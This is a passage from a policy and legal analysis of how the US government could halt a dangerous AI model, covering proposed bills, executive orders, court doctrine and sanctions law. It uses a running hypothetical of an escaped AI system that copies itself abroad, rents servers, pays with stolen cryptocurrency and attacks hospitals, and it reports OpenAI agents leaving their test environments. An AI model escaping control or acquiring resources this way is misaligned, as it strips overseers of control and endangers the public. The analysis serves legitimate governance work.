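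## Powers enacted in advance, and voluntary agreements

Congress could pass a law now that lets officials stop a dangerous AI model within hours of a future incident. With this standby power, Congress would finish the slow work of drafting and voting before the incident. The Trump administration favours asking AI companies to cooperate, which requires neither emergency orders nor new laws.

### What a standby law has to settle

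Congress gave the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) standby power to ground aircraft decades ago. The FAA used it on 13 March 2019 to ground the Boeing 737 MAX, three days after the model's second crash in five months. The order stayed in force for 20 months, until Boeing had changed the flight-control software involved in both crashes. Regulators in China and Europe had already grounded the aircraft before the FAA did, so having the power did not guarantee that the FAA would use it quickly.

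Aviation law also lets an order take effect before it is reviewed. In an emergency, the FAA can immediately revoke a pilot's certificate. The pilot then has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, to decide whether there was an emergency, and the board must answer within five days.

The trigger would be the hardest part of an AI law to write. Officials can easily prove harm that has already happened, but by then an escaped system may have spread. A trigger based on predicted harm would let them act sooner, but with a greater risk of mistakes. Choosing who decides involves a similar trade-off. A Cabinet secretary can sign an order the same day, while a judge will want evidence and will usually want to hear from the company. A law could let the secretary suspend a model for a few days and require a judge's approval for anything longer. It would also need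 to specify what new evidence would justify each extension.

The June export control order raised a worry about favouritism, and preventing it needs a separate rule. A standby law could require officials to publish the test a model failed and apply the same test to every model of similar ability.

### Bills that would let the government block a model

The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, comes closest to a standby power. The bill would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict the development or deployment of a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to BillTrack50, a site that tracks legislation. Because the power would cover development, the Secretary could stop a training run or an internal test as well as a public release.

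Other parts of the bill would give the Secretary some evidence before an emergency. The newsletter Policy Gradients explains that every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents. Licensed outside organisations would check the largest developers' safety practices. The bill would override some state laws on transparency, auditing and incident reporting. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsor it, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

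In September 2026, Senators John Thune (the majority leader), Ted Cruz (the Commerce Committee chair) and Amy Klobuchar (a Democrat) were negotiating a different bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described its terms before any text was public. Developers would have a duty to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could then challenge the decision in federal court, an order that favours speed.

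The negotiators had not settled how much power the government should have or who should run the safety tests. One option was to let the Commerce Secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). By the end of the month the talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold that the committee could not take up the bill until after the November election.

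Some bills would create a permanent testing requirement instead of an emergency power. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would bar companies from deploying the most advanced systems unless they took part in a federal testing programme. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the two senators were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote on AI legislation a year later. Such a requirement would apply without officials first having to recognise an emergency. But it would cover only models that have not been deployed, so it would not help with one that had already escaped.

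### Amodei's proposals

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made one of the most detailed cases for a government power to block AI models. He argued that AI could change completely in the several years that Congress can take to act. He proposed rules modelled on the FAA's, under which qualified outsiders would test the most powerful models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. If those tests led the government to conclude that a model posed unacceptable risks, it could block or reverse the model's release. Amodei wanted to limit the power to those four risks and to protect companies against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

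Anthropic's framework of the same title, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, but only if the developer earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development. Fines would depend on a company's global revenue and rise with repeated violations. The framework described plans for dealing with loss of control as less developed than those for biological and cyber risks, and listed infrastructure for containing or shutting down out-of-control systems as a promising direction for research.

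In October Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress, and the draft set a much higher bar. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Automated AI research was no longer among the listed dangers. A judge in Washington would decide whether to halt the model, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

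The draft would give outside evaluators 72 hours after finishing an assessment to notify the Commerce Department of an imminent risk. An escaped system that doubled daily would grow eightfold in that time, before a judge had seen any evidence. A careful evaluator could report much sooner, but a law meant for emergencies should probably require faster reporting.

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it could make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is today. If a new law let the government block a model only with a judge's approval, a President who used an export control letter instead could lose in court, as Truman did, for ignoring a procedure that Congress had provided. Congress could avoid this by stating in the law that existing powers remain available, although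 that would also preserve the risk of abuse.

Anthropic confirmed that the draft was genuine and said it contained the proposals in its June framework. After safety advocates criticized the bill, the company said it would revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

| Proposal | What the government could stop | Trigger | Who decides | Status |
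|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's June framework | Deployment | Unacceptable risk in one of four areas | The government, using outside tests | Published June 2026 |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Release or use | Imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or over 50 deaths or serious injuries | A judge in Washington | Under revision, as of October |
| FRONTIER Act | Development or deployment | Imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce Secretary | Pending in a House committee |
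| Senate negotiators' bill | Release | Model judged unsafe | The government; the company can then sue | Talks stalled in September |

Amodei went further on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside AI companies, speed limits on AI systems that build their own successors, and government control over the pace of frontier development. Under the speed limits, a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposed a general pause, which he considered infeasible and undesirable.

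The November plan would also let the government block risky training, whereas the June proposal covered only deployment. This matters because OpenAI agents got out of their test environments during testing in 2026, and a power limited to releases would have given officials no way to step in.

### The charge of regulatory capture

The November plan met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). Axios reported in December that David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, called the plan "regulatory capture", which is when a regulator ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control, often by keeping out their competitors.

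Anthropic's position makes the charge somewhat more plausible. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that the company was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown in September. A slowdown that applied equally to every company would tend to preserve the leader's advantage. The leaked draft would also let AI companies pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Evaluators who wanted to be hired again would still have a reason to be lenient.

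The usual version of the objection, that large companies want rules start-ups cannot afford, applies less well to Anthropic's proposals. A start-up with $50 million in revenue and a $200 million research budget would fall far below both financial thresholds in the June framework. The cost would fall on Anthropic and its largest rivals, which can afford lawyers and compliance staff.

Amodei partly anticipates Sacks's objection in his November essay. He writes that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission, and he announced that it had begun to follow some of the proposed rules voluntarily. This is evidence that he is sincere, but a sincere proposal can still favour the company that wrote it. The objection would be easier to answer if Congress set the thresholds itself and the government chose and paid the evaluators.

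Sacks and the safety advocates both suspected Anthropic of serving its own interests, but for opposite reasons. The advocates thought the October draft would restrain the government too much, while Sacks objected to a plan for more regulation. A bill that satisfied one side would probably lose the other's support, which makes even a modest standby power harder to pass.

### Executive Order 14409

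The administration's main framework for voluntary cooperation is Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It covers models with advanced hacking abilities. Officials develop a classified test of those abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies and, if it does, can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

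The access gives officials time to look for dangerous abilities and to start repairing the software weaknesses that a model can find. The order also creates a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate those repairs. But a model that is dangerous for another reason, such as its knowledge of biology, could fall outside the review.

No developer has to take part. The order's clause against mandatory licensing also covers preclearance and permits, according to the law firm blog Alston Privacy. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline, if the government defines the covered models too narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the risks. The order provides no new money for the work.

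The clause limits only what officials can do under the order's section on frontier models. It does not repeal any statute, so the Commerce Department could still use export control law against Anthropic that month. Other developers could see from this that the government had stronger measures available. Cooperation is then voluntary in law, but a company may reasonably fear the consequences of refusing.

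### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Trump signed another order and announced an accord with the industry. The order rebranded AI as "super intelligence" across federal agencies (The News International, *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'*, 2026). Six companies signed the accord, which covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). At the announcement the Vice President praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

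Cooperation has advantages in an emergency. Developers know their own systems best, and a developer that trusts the government may report an escape before officials could discover it. A company can also stop its own system without waiting for lawyers to find a suitable statute, as OpenAI did when it paused training in September.

The accord still leaves most of the checking to the companies. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". Audits can reveal poor safeguards before an incident, but they do not give officials a way to switch systems off afterwards. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force. The President could do that by signature alone only if existing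 law allowed it.

The Washington Examiner reported that on 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. A presidential task force can coordinate agencies and speed up decisions, but it cannot create new authority over private companies. To stop a model, the task force would have to persuade the developer or ask an agency such as the Commerce Department to use an existing power.

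### If a company refuses

Sharing a model for review under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary, so the government cannot use the order to fine a developer that refuses or to delay the model's release. The order directs prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers, but it creates no new crimes. The September accord also has no penalties for a company that signed it and ignored it. The Federal Trade Commission might treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice, but such a case would come too late to contain an escaped system.

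The government would then have to rely on export controls, IEEPA or its other existing powers, with the same doubts about whether they fit. Voluntary agreements can make that situation less common, but they cannot resolve it. Under a standby law, the company would know in advance what the government could do and what officials would have to prove. The companies at the White House meeting were Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. A foreign cloud company that accepts cryptocurrency to rent servers to an escaped AI system has made no such commitment to the US government.

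## How courts read emergency statutes since Loper Bright

A company that receives an emergency order after an AI incident can ask a judge whether the statute behind the order authorises it. The answer depends more on the statute's wording than on *Loper Bright*. Many commentators saw that decision as a serious problem for AI regulation because it ended a 40-year-old rule that had favoured the government in such cases.

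### From Chevron to Loper Bright

*Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984) gave judges two steps for reviewing an agency's interpretation of a statute it administers. The judge first asked whether Congress had directly addressed the precise question. If it had, the judge enforced Congress's answer. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the judge had to accept the agency's interpretation as long as it was permissible, even if the judge would have interpreted the words differently.

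Suppose a 1955 law lets the Labor Secretary shut down "hazardous machinery", a phrase invented for this example. An AI model in a data centre starts attacking hospital networks, and the Secretary orders the company to switch it off. Under *Chevron*, a judge would have found at the first step that Congress had not considered in 1955 whether an AI model was machinery. At the second step, the Secretary could have argued that servers are machines and that the model controls what they do. That interpretation is at least permissible, so the order would have stood.

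Since *Loper Bright*, the judge has to decide what "machinery" means, and the Secretary can win only by persuading the judge that the government's interpretation is the best one. The judge would consult dictionaries from the 1950s, the surrounding words and the rest of the law. If the same sentence mentioned boilers and cranes, and other sections required guards over moving parts, the judge would probably conclude that Congress meant physical equipment that injures workers. The order would then fail, even though the law and the danger were unchanged.

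In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a case about a rule that made fishing companies pay for observers on their boats, the U.S. Supreme Court held that *Chevron* conflicted with the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), under which courts decide "all relevant questions of law". Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that Congress may leave many ambiguities by accident, so an ambiguity doesn't show that Congress wanted an agency to resolve it. He concluded that judges should resolve ambiguities, especially when the dispute is about the limits of the agency's own power.

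Judges can still give some weight to an agency's interpretation, depending on how thorough, well reasoned and consistent it is. They have traditionally given the most respect to interpretations that officials adopted soon after Congress passed the law and have kept ever since. An emergency AI order would do badly by that standard, because officials would be applying a statute from 1950 or 1977 to a new technology, and their lawyers might have written the interpretation overnight.

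### What Loper Bright left in place

Congress can still expressly give an agency discretion. If the 1955 law covered "machinery that the Secretary considers hazardous", a judge would decide what counted as machinery, but the Secretary would decide which machines were hazardous. The judge would check only that the Secretary had stayed within that power and given sensible reasons. Congress could do the same in a standby law by letting the Commerce Secretary suspend any AI system that the Secretary finds poses an imminent risk of mass casualties.

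Courts also still defer to an agency's findings of fact. If the Secretary found that the model had broken into 40 hospitals and that a narrower order would not stop it, a judge would ask whether the evidence reasonably supported those findings, not whether the judge would have made the same ones. Because so much deference survives, *After Chevron* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2024) warned that *Loper Bright* was no "silver bullet" for challenging federal agencies.

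Technical facts can also help the government with legal questions. Roberts accepted that an agency's interpretation may be especially informative when it rests on facts within its expertise. For example, if a case depended on whether a company had "transferred" a model, a judge might learn a lot from the Commerce Department's account of how weights move between servers.

A separate rule covers an agency's interpretation of its own regulations. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), the Supreme Court let courts keep deferring to these interpretations, but only under strict conditions. The regulation must still be ambiguous after the judge has tried every ordinary method of interpretation. The agency's interpretation must also be reasonable, represent its official position, draw on its expertise and reflect its fair and considered judgement.

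*Kisor* matters for AI because much of the detail of export control law is in regulations that BIS wrote. But the Court refuses to defer to a new interpretation that unfairly surprises the companies it affects, so BIS would struggle to get deference for an interpretation it first announced in an urgent letter to one AI company. A future Court may also overrule *Kisor* by extending Roberts's reasoning in *Loper Bright* to regulations, since the APA provision he relied on also covers the meaning of agency actions.

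### When the President signs the order

In *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), the Supreme Court held that the President is not an "agency" under the Administrative Procedure Act. A company therefore can't challenge a President's order, as it could an agency's rule, on the grounds that officials explained it badly, ignored important evidence or wrongly skipped public comment. It can still argue that the President had no power to issue the order, as the steel companies did in 1952. But if a statute leaves a decision entirely to the President's discretion, courts generally won't review how the President made it.

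Most presidential orders on AI would need an agency to carry them out, and a company could often challenge the agency's action under the Administrative Procedure Act. Export controls are a major exception, since Congress has exempted them from most of that Act. The government can therefore avoid some objections by choosing who signs an order and which statute it cites, but it can't avoid the question of whether the statute authorises the order.

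*Loper Bright* interpreted the APA, so it doesn't govern a President's own interpretation of a statute, but this makes little practical difference. When President Trump's tariffs reached the Supreme Court, no Justice deferred to his interpretation of IEEPA. The three who agreed with him argued that his reading was correct, not merely permissible.

### The tariff case

The leading case on emergency statutes is now the U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. In early 2025 President Trump declared national emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, then used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to impose tariffs on imports from almost every country. At one point the total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145 percent. Several small businesses and 12 states sued. IEEPA lets the President "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property in an emergency.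 On 20 February 2026 the Court ruled, by six votes to three, that this does not include the power to impose tariffs.

Roberts's majority opinion relied on ordinary methods of interpretation. IEEPA uses nine verbs to describe the President's powers, including "investigate", "block", "regulate" and "prohibit", but never mentions tariffs or duties. The government couldn't identify any other statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. IEEPA also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax, so the government's reading of "regulate" would have made part of the Act unconstitutional. And in nearly 50 years no earlier President had used the Act to impose a tariff.

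Justice Elena Kagan supported the point about wording by counting the powers in IEEPA. The statute's nine verbs apply to 11 kinds of transaction, which makes 99 possible powers. Besides the one in dispute, the other 98 let the President penalise, restrict or control foreign commerce, and none involves raising money. A power to tax would therefore be unlike the rest.

Roberts also relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorisation from Congress, but only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined that part of his opinion. Courts applying the doctrine are especially suspicious when officials find a sweeping new power in the general words of an old statute. In 2023, for example, the Court held that a power to "waive or modify" the rules on student loans did not let the Education Secretary cancel $430 billion of debt. Roberts thought the tariffs were an even clearer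 case, because the government itself cited projections that they would reduce the deficit by $4 trillion.

The government replied that the doctrine should not apply to emergency statutes, which Congress writes broadly so that Presidents can respond to the unexpected. Roberts rejected that exception, quoting Justice Jackson's warning in the steel case that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". He objected that, on the government's reading, a President could gain unlimited tariff power by declaring an emergency, while Congress would need a veto-proof majority to take it back. He also rejected the government's argument that tariffs were a matter of foreign affairs, because the Constitution gives Congress alone the power to impose them in peacetime.

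The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) explains that this part of the opinion doesn't bind lower courts because only three Justices supported it. Two of the three, Gorsuch and Barrett, disagreed about what the major questions doctrine is. Gorsuch sees it as a separate rule that stops Presidents from taking powers that Congress would find almost impossible to recover, while Barrett sees it as part of reading a statute in context. Kagan thought the Court didn't need the doctrine because the tariffs failed without it.

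Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the three dissenters, argued that tariffs are a traditional way of regulating imports. In 1971 President Nixon imposed a 10 percent tariff on most imports, and a court later upheld it under wording in IEEPA's predecessor that Congress then reused in IEEPA. Kavanaugh also found it odd that a President could block every import from China but not charge a $1 tariff on one. He thought IEEPA was clear enough to satisfy the major questions doctrine. He also wouldn't apply that doctrine to foreign affairs, because Congress usually wants Presidents to have wide discretion there.

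| Justices | Does IEEPA allow tariffs? | Major questions doctrine |
|---|---|---|
| Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett | No | Applies, even to emergency statutes |
| Kagan, Sotomayor, Jackson | No | Unnecessary, because ordinary interpretation gives the answer |
| Kavanaugh, Thomas, Alito | Yes | Satisfied by IEEPA's wording, and does not apply to foreign affairs |

### An AI order that blocks or licenses

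An order blocking transactions would be much easier to defend than a tariff. IEEPA's text includes the words "block" and "prohibit", and the majority gave blocking imports and prohibiting transactions as examples of what the Act allows. If the escaped AI system in the earlier example rented servers through a foreign company, an order barring American cloud companies from dealing with that company would closely resemble many earlier sanctions.

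IEEPA's text also supports licensing, since it lets the President act through "instructions, licenses, or otherwise". Charging for the licence would be riskier. A Lawfare commentary concluded that IEEPA does not seem to authorise financial exactions of any kind. The government might be able to make a cloud company get a licence before renting a large computing cluster to a foreign customer. If it also charged $1,000 for each chip, the company could argue that the fee was a tax, as the importers did.

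The majority didn't decide how far the power to regulate imports extends, so a very broad AI order could still fail. Gorsuch discussed four clues that courts use in major questions cases: whether officials have found a new power in an old statute, how earlier administrations interpreted that statute, whether the subject fits the officials' expertise, and whether officials rely on vague or general words. He thought all but expertise counted against the tariffs.

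An order cutting off one foreign customer would do well on these tests, because Presidents have used IEEPA this way for decades. An order requiring every American developer to get a licence before running a frontier model would do much worse, because no President has used IEEPA to license an entire domestic industry and the government would have to base that power on the general word "regulate".

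The June export control order may not help the government much as a precedent. Roberts gave little weight to Nixon's tariffs, the only earlier example the government could find. The June order was also brief, and it rested on a different statute. But BIS has restricted technology for decades, so the government could present an AI order as a new use of a familiar power. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court’s Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026) points out that companies can now cite Roberts's reasoning when they challenge sanctions and export restrictions.

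The number of Justices who would apply the major questions doctrine to an AI order depends on whether they see the order as a matter of foreign affairs. Kavanaugh counted six who apparently would not apply the doctrine to foreign affairs: the three dissenters and the three who don't accept it at all. But the dissenters do accept it in domestic cases, where they would join Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett, making six in favour of applying it. An order about an American model that runs in Virginia and serves American customers could easily look domestic, even if the President also cited a foreign threat.

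The government would therefore want to describe its order as foreign policy. The Cato Institute's *IEEPA tariffs and Supreme Court* warned that almost every subject, including technology policy, has an international side, so a broad foreign-affairs exception would let Presidents control much of the domestic economy. Gorsuch suggested a narrower test, under which the doctrine might apply with less force where the President has independent constitutional power over the subject. A Lawfare article has since applied his approach to civilian export controls and restrictions on foreign investment.

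After a serious AI incident, a company challenging an emergency order would probably gain little by denying that there was an emergency. It would do better to argue that the order went beyond the statute. The tariff challengers also argued that trade deficits and drug trafficking were not the "unusual and extraordinary" threats that IEEPA requires, but the majority didn't rule on that argument and the dissenters thought it weak.

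### Whether Congress can delegate this much

A company could also argue that Congress gave away too much power, however clearly it wrote the statute. The non-delegation doctrine bars Congress from giving away its power to legislate, but in practice courts require only that the statute provide an "intelligible principle" to guide the official who uses the power. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground only in 1935.

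The Court rejected another such challenge in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The case was about charges that telecommunications companies pay to fund phone and internet service in rural areas, schools and libraries. The challengers objected that Congress had not capped how much the Federal Communications Commission could raise. The Court held 6–3 that Congress had given the agency enough guidance by defining what the money was for. It also refused to create a stricter rule for laws that raise revenue, although Kagan's majority opinion accepted that Congress must give more guidance when a measure affects the whole economy.

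No Justice relied on the non-delegation doctrine to decide the tariff case. Kavanaugh thought IEEPA contained enough limits to satisfy the doctrine, including requirements for a foreign threat, a declared emergency and reports to Congress. He warned that the challengers' argument would also endanger most of the Act's other uses, such as asset freezes and embargoes.

Justice Clarence Thomas, writing only for himself, would let Congress freely delegate its power over foreign commerce, but not its power to make rules under which people can lose their life, liberty or property. He thinks those include rules for trade between states, so under his approach a standby law letting an official shut down American AI developers would be more vulnerable than one aimed at foreign companies. But the majority in *Consumers' Research* used the more lenient test. A standby law with a definite trigger, such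 as an imminent risk of mass casualties, would very probably pass it.

### Is Loper Bright the main threat?

Soon after *Loper Bright*, an article in Fortune (2024) argued that the ruling had changed the options for governing AI. The New Lines Institute's *How the U.S. Should Regulate AI After the End of Chevron Deference* called the ruling's effect on regulation urgent. FedScoop reported that the ruling gave companies another way to challenge AI rules and gave judges more influence over a technology they might not understand.

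These worries make the most sense for ordinary regulation. An agency that writes detailed AI rules has to win many disputes over the meaning of individual words, now without the deference courts gave under *Chevron*. According to WatersTechnology's *Chevron's absence leaves questions for elusive AI regulation in US*, Justice Kagan raised a similar problem at oral argument in *Loper Bright*, asking what would happen if Congress passed a sweeping AI law with "all kinds of delegations". Congress can reduce the difficulty by stating which decisions it is leaving to the agency.

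*Loper Bright* seems to have mattered less for emergency orders, because *Chevron* hadn't protected the most ambitious ones even when it was in force. Before *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court blocked three major responses to the pandemic: a nationwide ban on evictions in 2021, a vaccination rule for 84 million workers in 2022 and the student loan plan in 2023. When it decided *Loper Bright*, the Court had not deferred to an agency under *Chevron* since 2016. Chief Justice Roberts, who wrote *Loper Bright*, didn't cite it in the tariff decision, which he also wrote.

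The major questions doctrine threatens a sweeping order more than *Loper Bright* does, but its importance is also easy to exaggerate. Ronald Levin, a law professor, argues in The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* that the doctrine may matter less in future. He finds nothing in Roberts's opinion suggesting the result would have been different without the doctrine, and he thinks Barrett's support for it has become nominal at best.

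Courts can also uphold large emergency measures. In January 2022, on the same day the Court blocked the vaccination rule for 84 million workers, it upheld another for millions of healthcare workers. The statute behind the second rule didn't mention vaccines either, but the government had long required hospitals and their staff to take safety precautions. An AI order would have a better chance of being upheld if it resembled something the agency already did.

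The wording of the statute is the most important limit on an emergency AI order, and *Loper Bright* matters most where that wording is unclear. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), a federal appeals court held that the government could not sanction certain self-running cryptocurrency software because it was not "property" under IEEPA. Under *Chevron*, the Treasury could have argued that its definition of property only had to be permissible. Judges no longer have to accept the government's answer on whether an escaped AI system is property, or whether using a model over the internet is an export.

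## Whether IEEPA and sanctions reach an AI system

IEEPA works well against foreign people and companies that help an escaped AI system, but much less well against the system itself. The statute requires that the threat come wholly or substantially from abroad, that the President declare a national emergency over it, and that the government act on property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. An escaped model that was built by an American company and is running on American servers could fail the first and third requirements.

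### A threat from abroad

IEEPA requires an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to American security, foreign policy or the economy. An AI system that was breaking into hospitals would easily qualify, so any dispute would be about whether the threat came from abroad. It clearly would if foreign hackers stole a model and then lost control of it. The source would be less clear if an American model escaped from a data centre in Virginia, copied itself to servers in Romania and attacked American hospitals from there. The government would argue that the threat came from Romania, and a company challenging the order would argue for Virginia. IEEPA doesn't specify whether a threat's source is where it began or where it now operates. Judges have usually been reluctant to second-guess a President on such questions, which helps the government.

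If every copy of the system stayed in the United States, the government would have little basis for using IEEPA except the argument about foreign-made chips. The statute's history also counts against a purely domestic use. Casey and colleagues explain that in the 1930s Congress expanded IEEPA's predecessor, the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, to cover domestic as well as international transactions in peacetime emergencies. Congress passed IEEPA in 1977 to limit those powers.

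IEEPA requires the President to send Congress an immediate written report explaining the foreign source of the threat and the planned action, with further reports at least every six months. The President must also consult Congress beforehand "in every possible instance", which allows the President to act first when an attack is under way. Neither requirement lets Congress block the order.

### Emergencies declared in advance

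The President might not need to declare a new emergency. In April 2015 President Obama issued Executive Order 13694, which declared an emergency over malicious cyber activity from abroad. Obama, Trump and Biden renewed it, and OFAC uses it to sanction hackers and the people who help them. The order covers an attack if it originates substantially outside the United States or if people abroad direct it. It could therefore cover an attack launched from Romanian servers by an ownerless AI system, even if no human directed it.

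However, the activity must seriously threaten the country and have a purpose or effect that the order names, such as disrupting critical infrastructure or stealing money. A system that had only copied itself and paid its bills from its own earnings would fall outside the order, even if it might become dangerous. In June 2025 Trump also limited the order's criteria to foreign persons, so an American developer cannot be listed. A President could issue a new order with wider criteria on the day of an incident, but it would still have to meet IEEPA's conditions.

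Executive Order 13873, which Trump issued in May 2019, declared a separate emergency over foreign adversaries exploiting weaknesses in American information and communications technology. It lets the Commerce Department prohibit dealings in technology that those adversaries supply. In 2024 the department used it to ban Kaspersky, a Russian company, from selling its antivirus software in the United States. The order could support a similar ban on a Chinese company's AI service.

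The order would be a poor basis for restricting an American model. A Harvard Law Review essay considered whether it could have supported the June restrictions on Anthropic, and objected that it was designed for imports and requires officials to decide which countries or persons are adversaries. The essay judged IEEPA an even weaker basis for those restrictions than export control law.

### A foreign interest in property

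IEEPA's *Presidential authorities* section lets the President regulate or prohibit almost any dealing in property in which a foreign country or national has "any interest". That interest can be much less than ownership. In 2003 a federal appeals court upheld the freezing of a Texas charity's assets because Hamas, the Palestinian militant group, had an interest in them.

An AI company's contract with a customer in Germany gives that customer the foreign interest that IEEPA requires. IEEPA could therefore let the President stop an American company from selling access to a dangerous model abroad, unless one of the statute's exceptions applied. It would not let him stop the company from serving a customer in Ohio, so an order under IEEPA alone would leave most of the company's American business running.

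The escaped system might involve no foreign interest if it rented American servers through an account in an American's name and paid with money it earned from American readers. If it had instead stolen the money from a South Korean exchange, the exchange's claim to that money would be a foreign interest. If it ran on weights that a Chinese company had published under a licence, the government could argue that the company kept an interest in them. But officials might need days to trace the money or identify the model.

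Congress made this investigation somewhat easier in 2001, when it let the President block property during an investigation. OFAC could use that power to freeze a suspicious account at a cryptocurrency exchange before it had established who was behind it. IEEPA lets the President go further and take ownership of foreign property only when the United States is in armed hostilities or has been attacked by a foreign country or foreign nationals.

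### Weights, answers and the Berman Amendment

Even in an emergency, IEEPA exempts some foreign transactions, including personal communications that don't involve "a transfer of anything of value". A paid subscription to an AI model involves such a transfer, so the exemption probably doesn't cover it. The exemption is more likely to cover a free conversation, but a court would have to accept that an exchange with a company's software is personal.

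The exemption for informational materials is a bigger obstacle. Congress added it in 1988 through the Berman Amendment and widened it in 1994. It stops the President from restricting, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of information in any format. The statute's examples include films, photographs, CD-ROMs and news feeds. Judges relied on the exemption in 2020 when they blocked President Trump's restrictions on TikTok.

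Anyone can copy and distribute model weights, like the contents of a CD-ROM. But weights mainly serve as instructions for a computer, whereas a film conveys something to the person watching it. LawAI makes this distinction when discussing the First Amendment, and the government could make it about IEEPA too.

A model's answers are much more obviously information than its weights are. But OFAC's regulations protect only material that already exists at the time of the transaction, and a model generates its answer after the customer asks. Weights therefore have a better claim to protection under that test than the answers they produce. A court might reject the test, however, because the statute doesn't limit the exemption to existing material. Legion Legaltech, which sued over the June order, argued that Anthropic's Fable model was itself informational material.

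The Berman Amendment's protection for information excludes material covered by espionage law and some exports that an older export control law restricted. Congress repealed the relevant parts of that older law in 2018, but IEEPA still cites them. The government would argue that the current export control law takes their place, while a challenger would argue that the export exclusion now refers to nothing. Winning this argument might not help the government much, since it could already restrict the same export under export control law.

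These exemptions matter far less for computing and payments, because renting out a server or exchanging cryptocurrency for dollars is not a transfer of information in any ordinary sense. Of the four channels the escaped system uses, IEEPA is therefore strongest against those two, as long as someone foreign is involved.

### How OFAC designates a target

A designation begins with an executive order that describes who can be sanctioned. The President delegates the choice of targets to the Treasury, which delegates it to OFAC. Investigators collect evidence that a target meets the order's criteria and set it out in a memorandum. OFAC then adds the target to its public list, with aliases, addresses and any cryptocurrency wallets it has identified.

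The designation takes effect at once, without a warning that would give the target time to move its money. OFAC blocked the cryptocurrency service Tornado Cash on 8 August 2022, three days before the official notice was scheduled for publication (OFAC 2022). Preparing the case for a designation takes longer than announcing it. If the target sues, judges ask whether substantial evidence supports the decision. IEEPA lets the government show them classified evidence in private, which would be useful if the evidence revealed how to misuse a model.

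Once OFAC lists a target, banks must freeze the target's money they hold, exchanges must freeze its cryptocurrency in their custody, and cloud companies must stop renting servers to it. They must report blocked property to OFAC within ten business days. The same restrictions apply to any company at least half owned by listed persons, even if OFAC hasn't named it. Anyone who needs an exception can apply for a licence, and the target can ask OFAC to remove it from the list.

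Companies have strong reasons to comply quickly. IEEPA sets the maximum civil penalty at $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and the government raises the first figure for inflation. A cloud company that rented a listed customer a server for $1,000 could be fined $250,000 or more, even if it didn't know who the customer was. IEEPA also protects companies that follow an order in good faith, so a host that mistakenly cut off a customer would have a defence if that customer sued.

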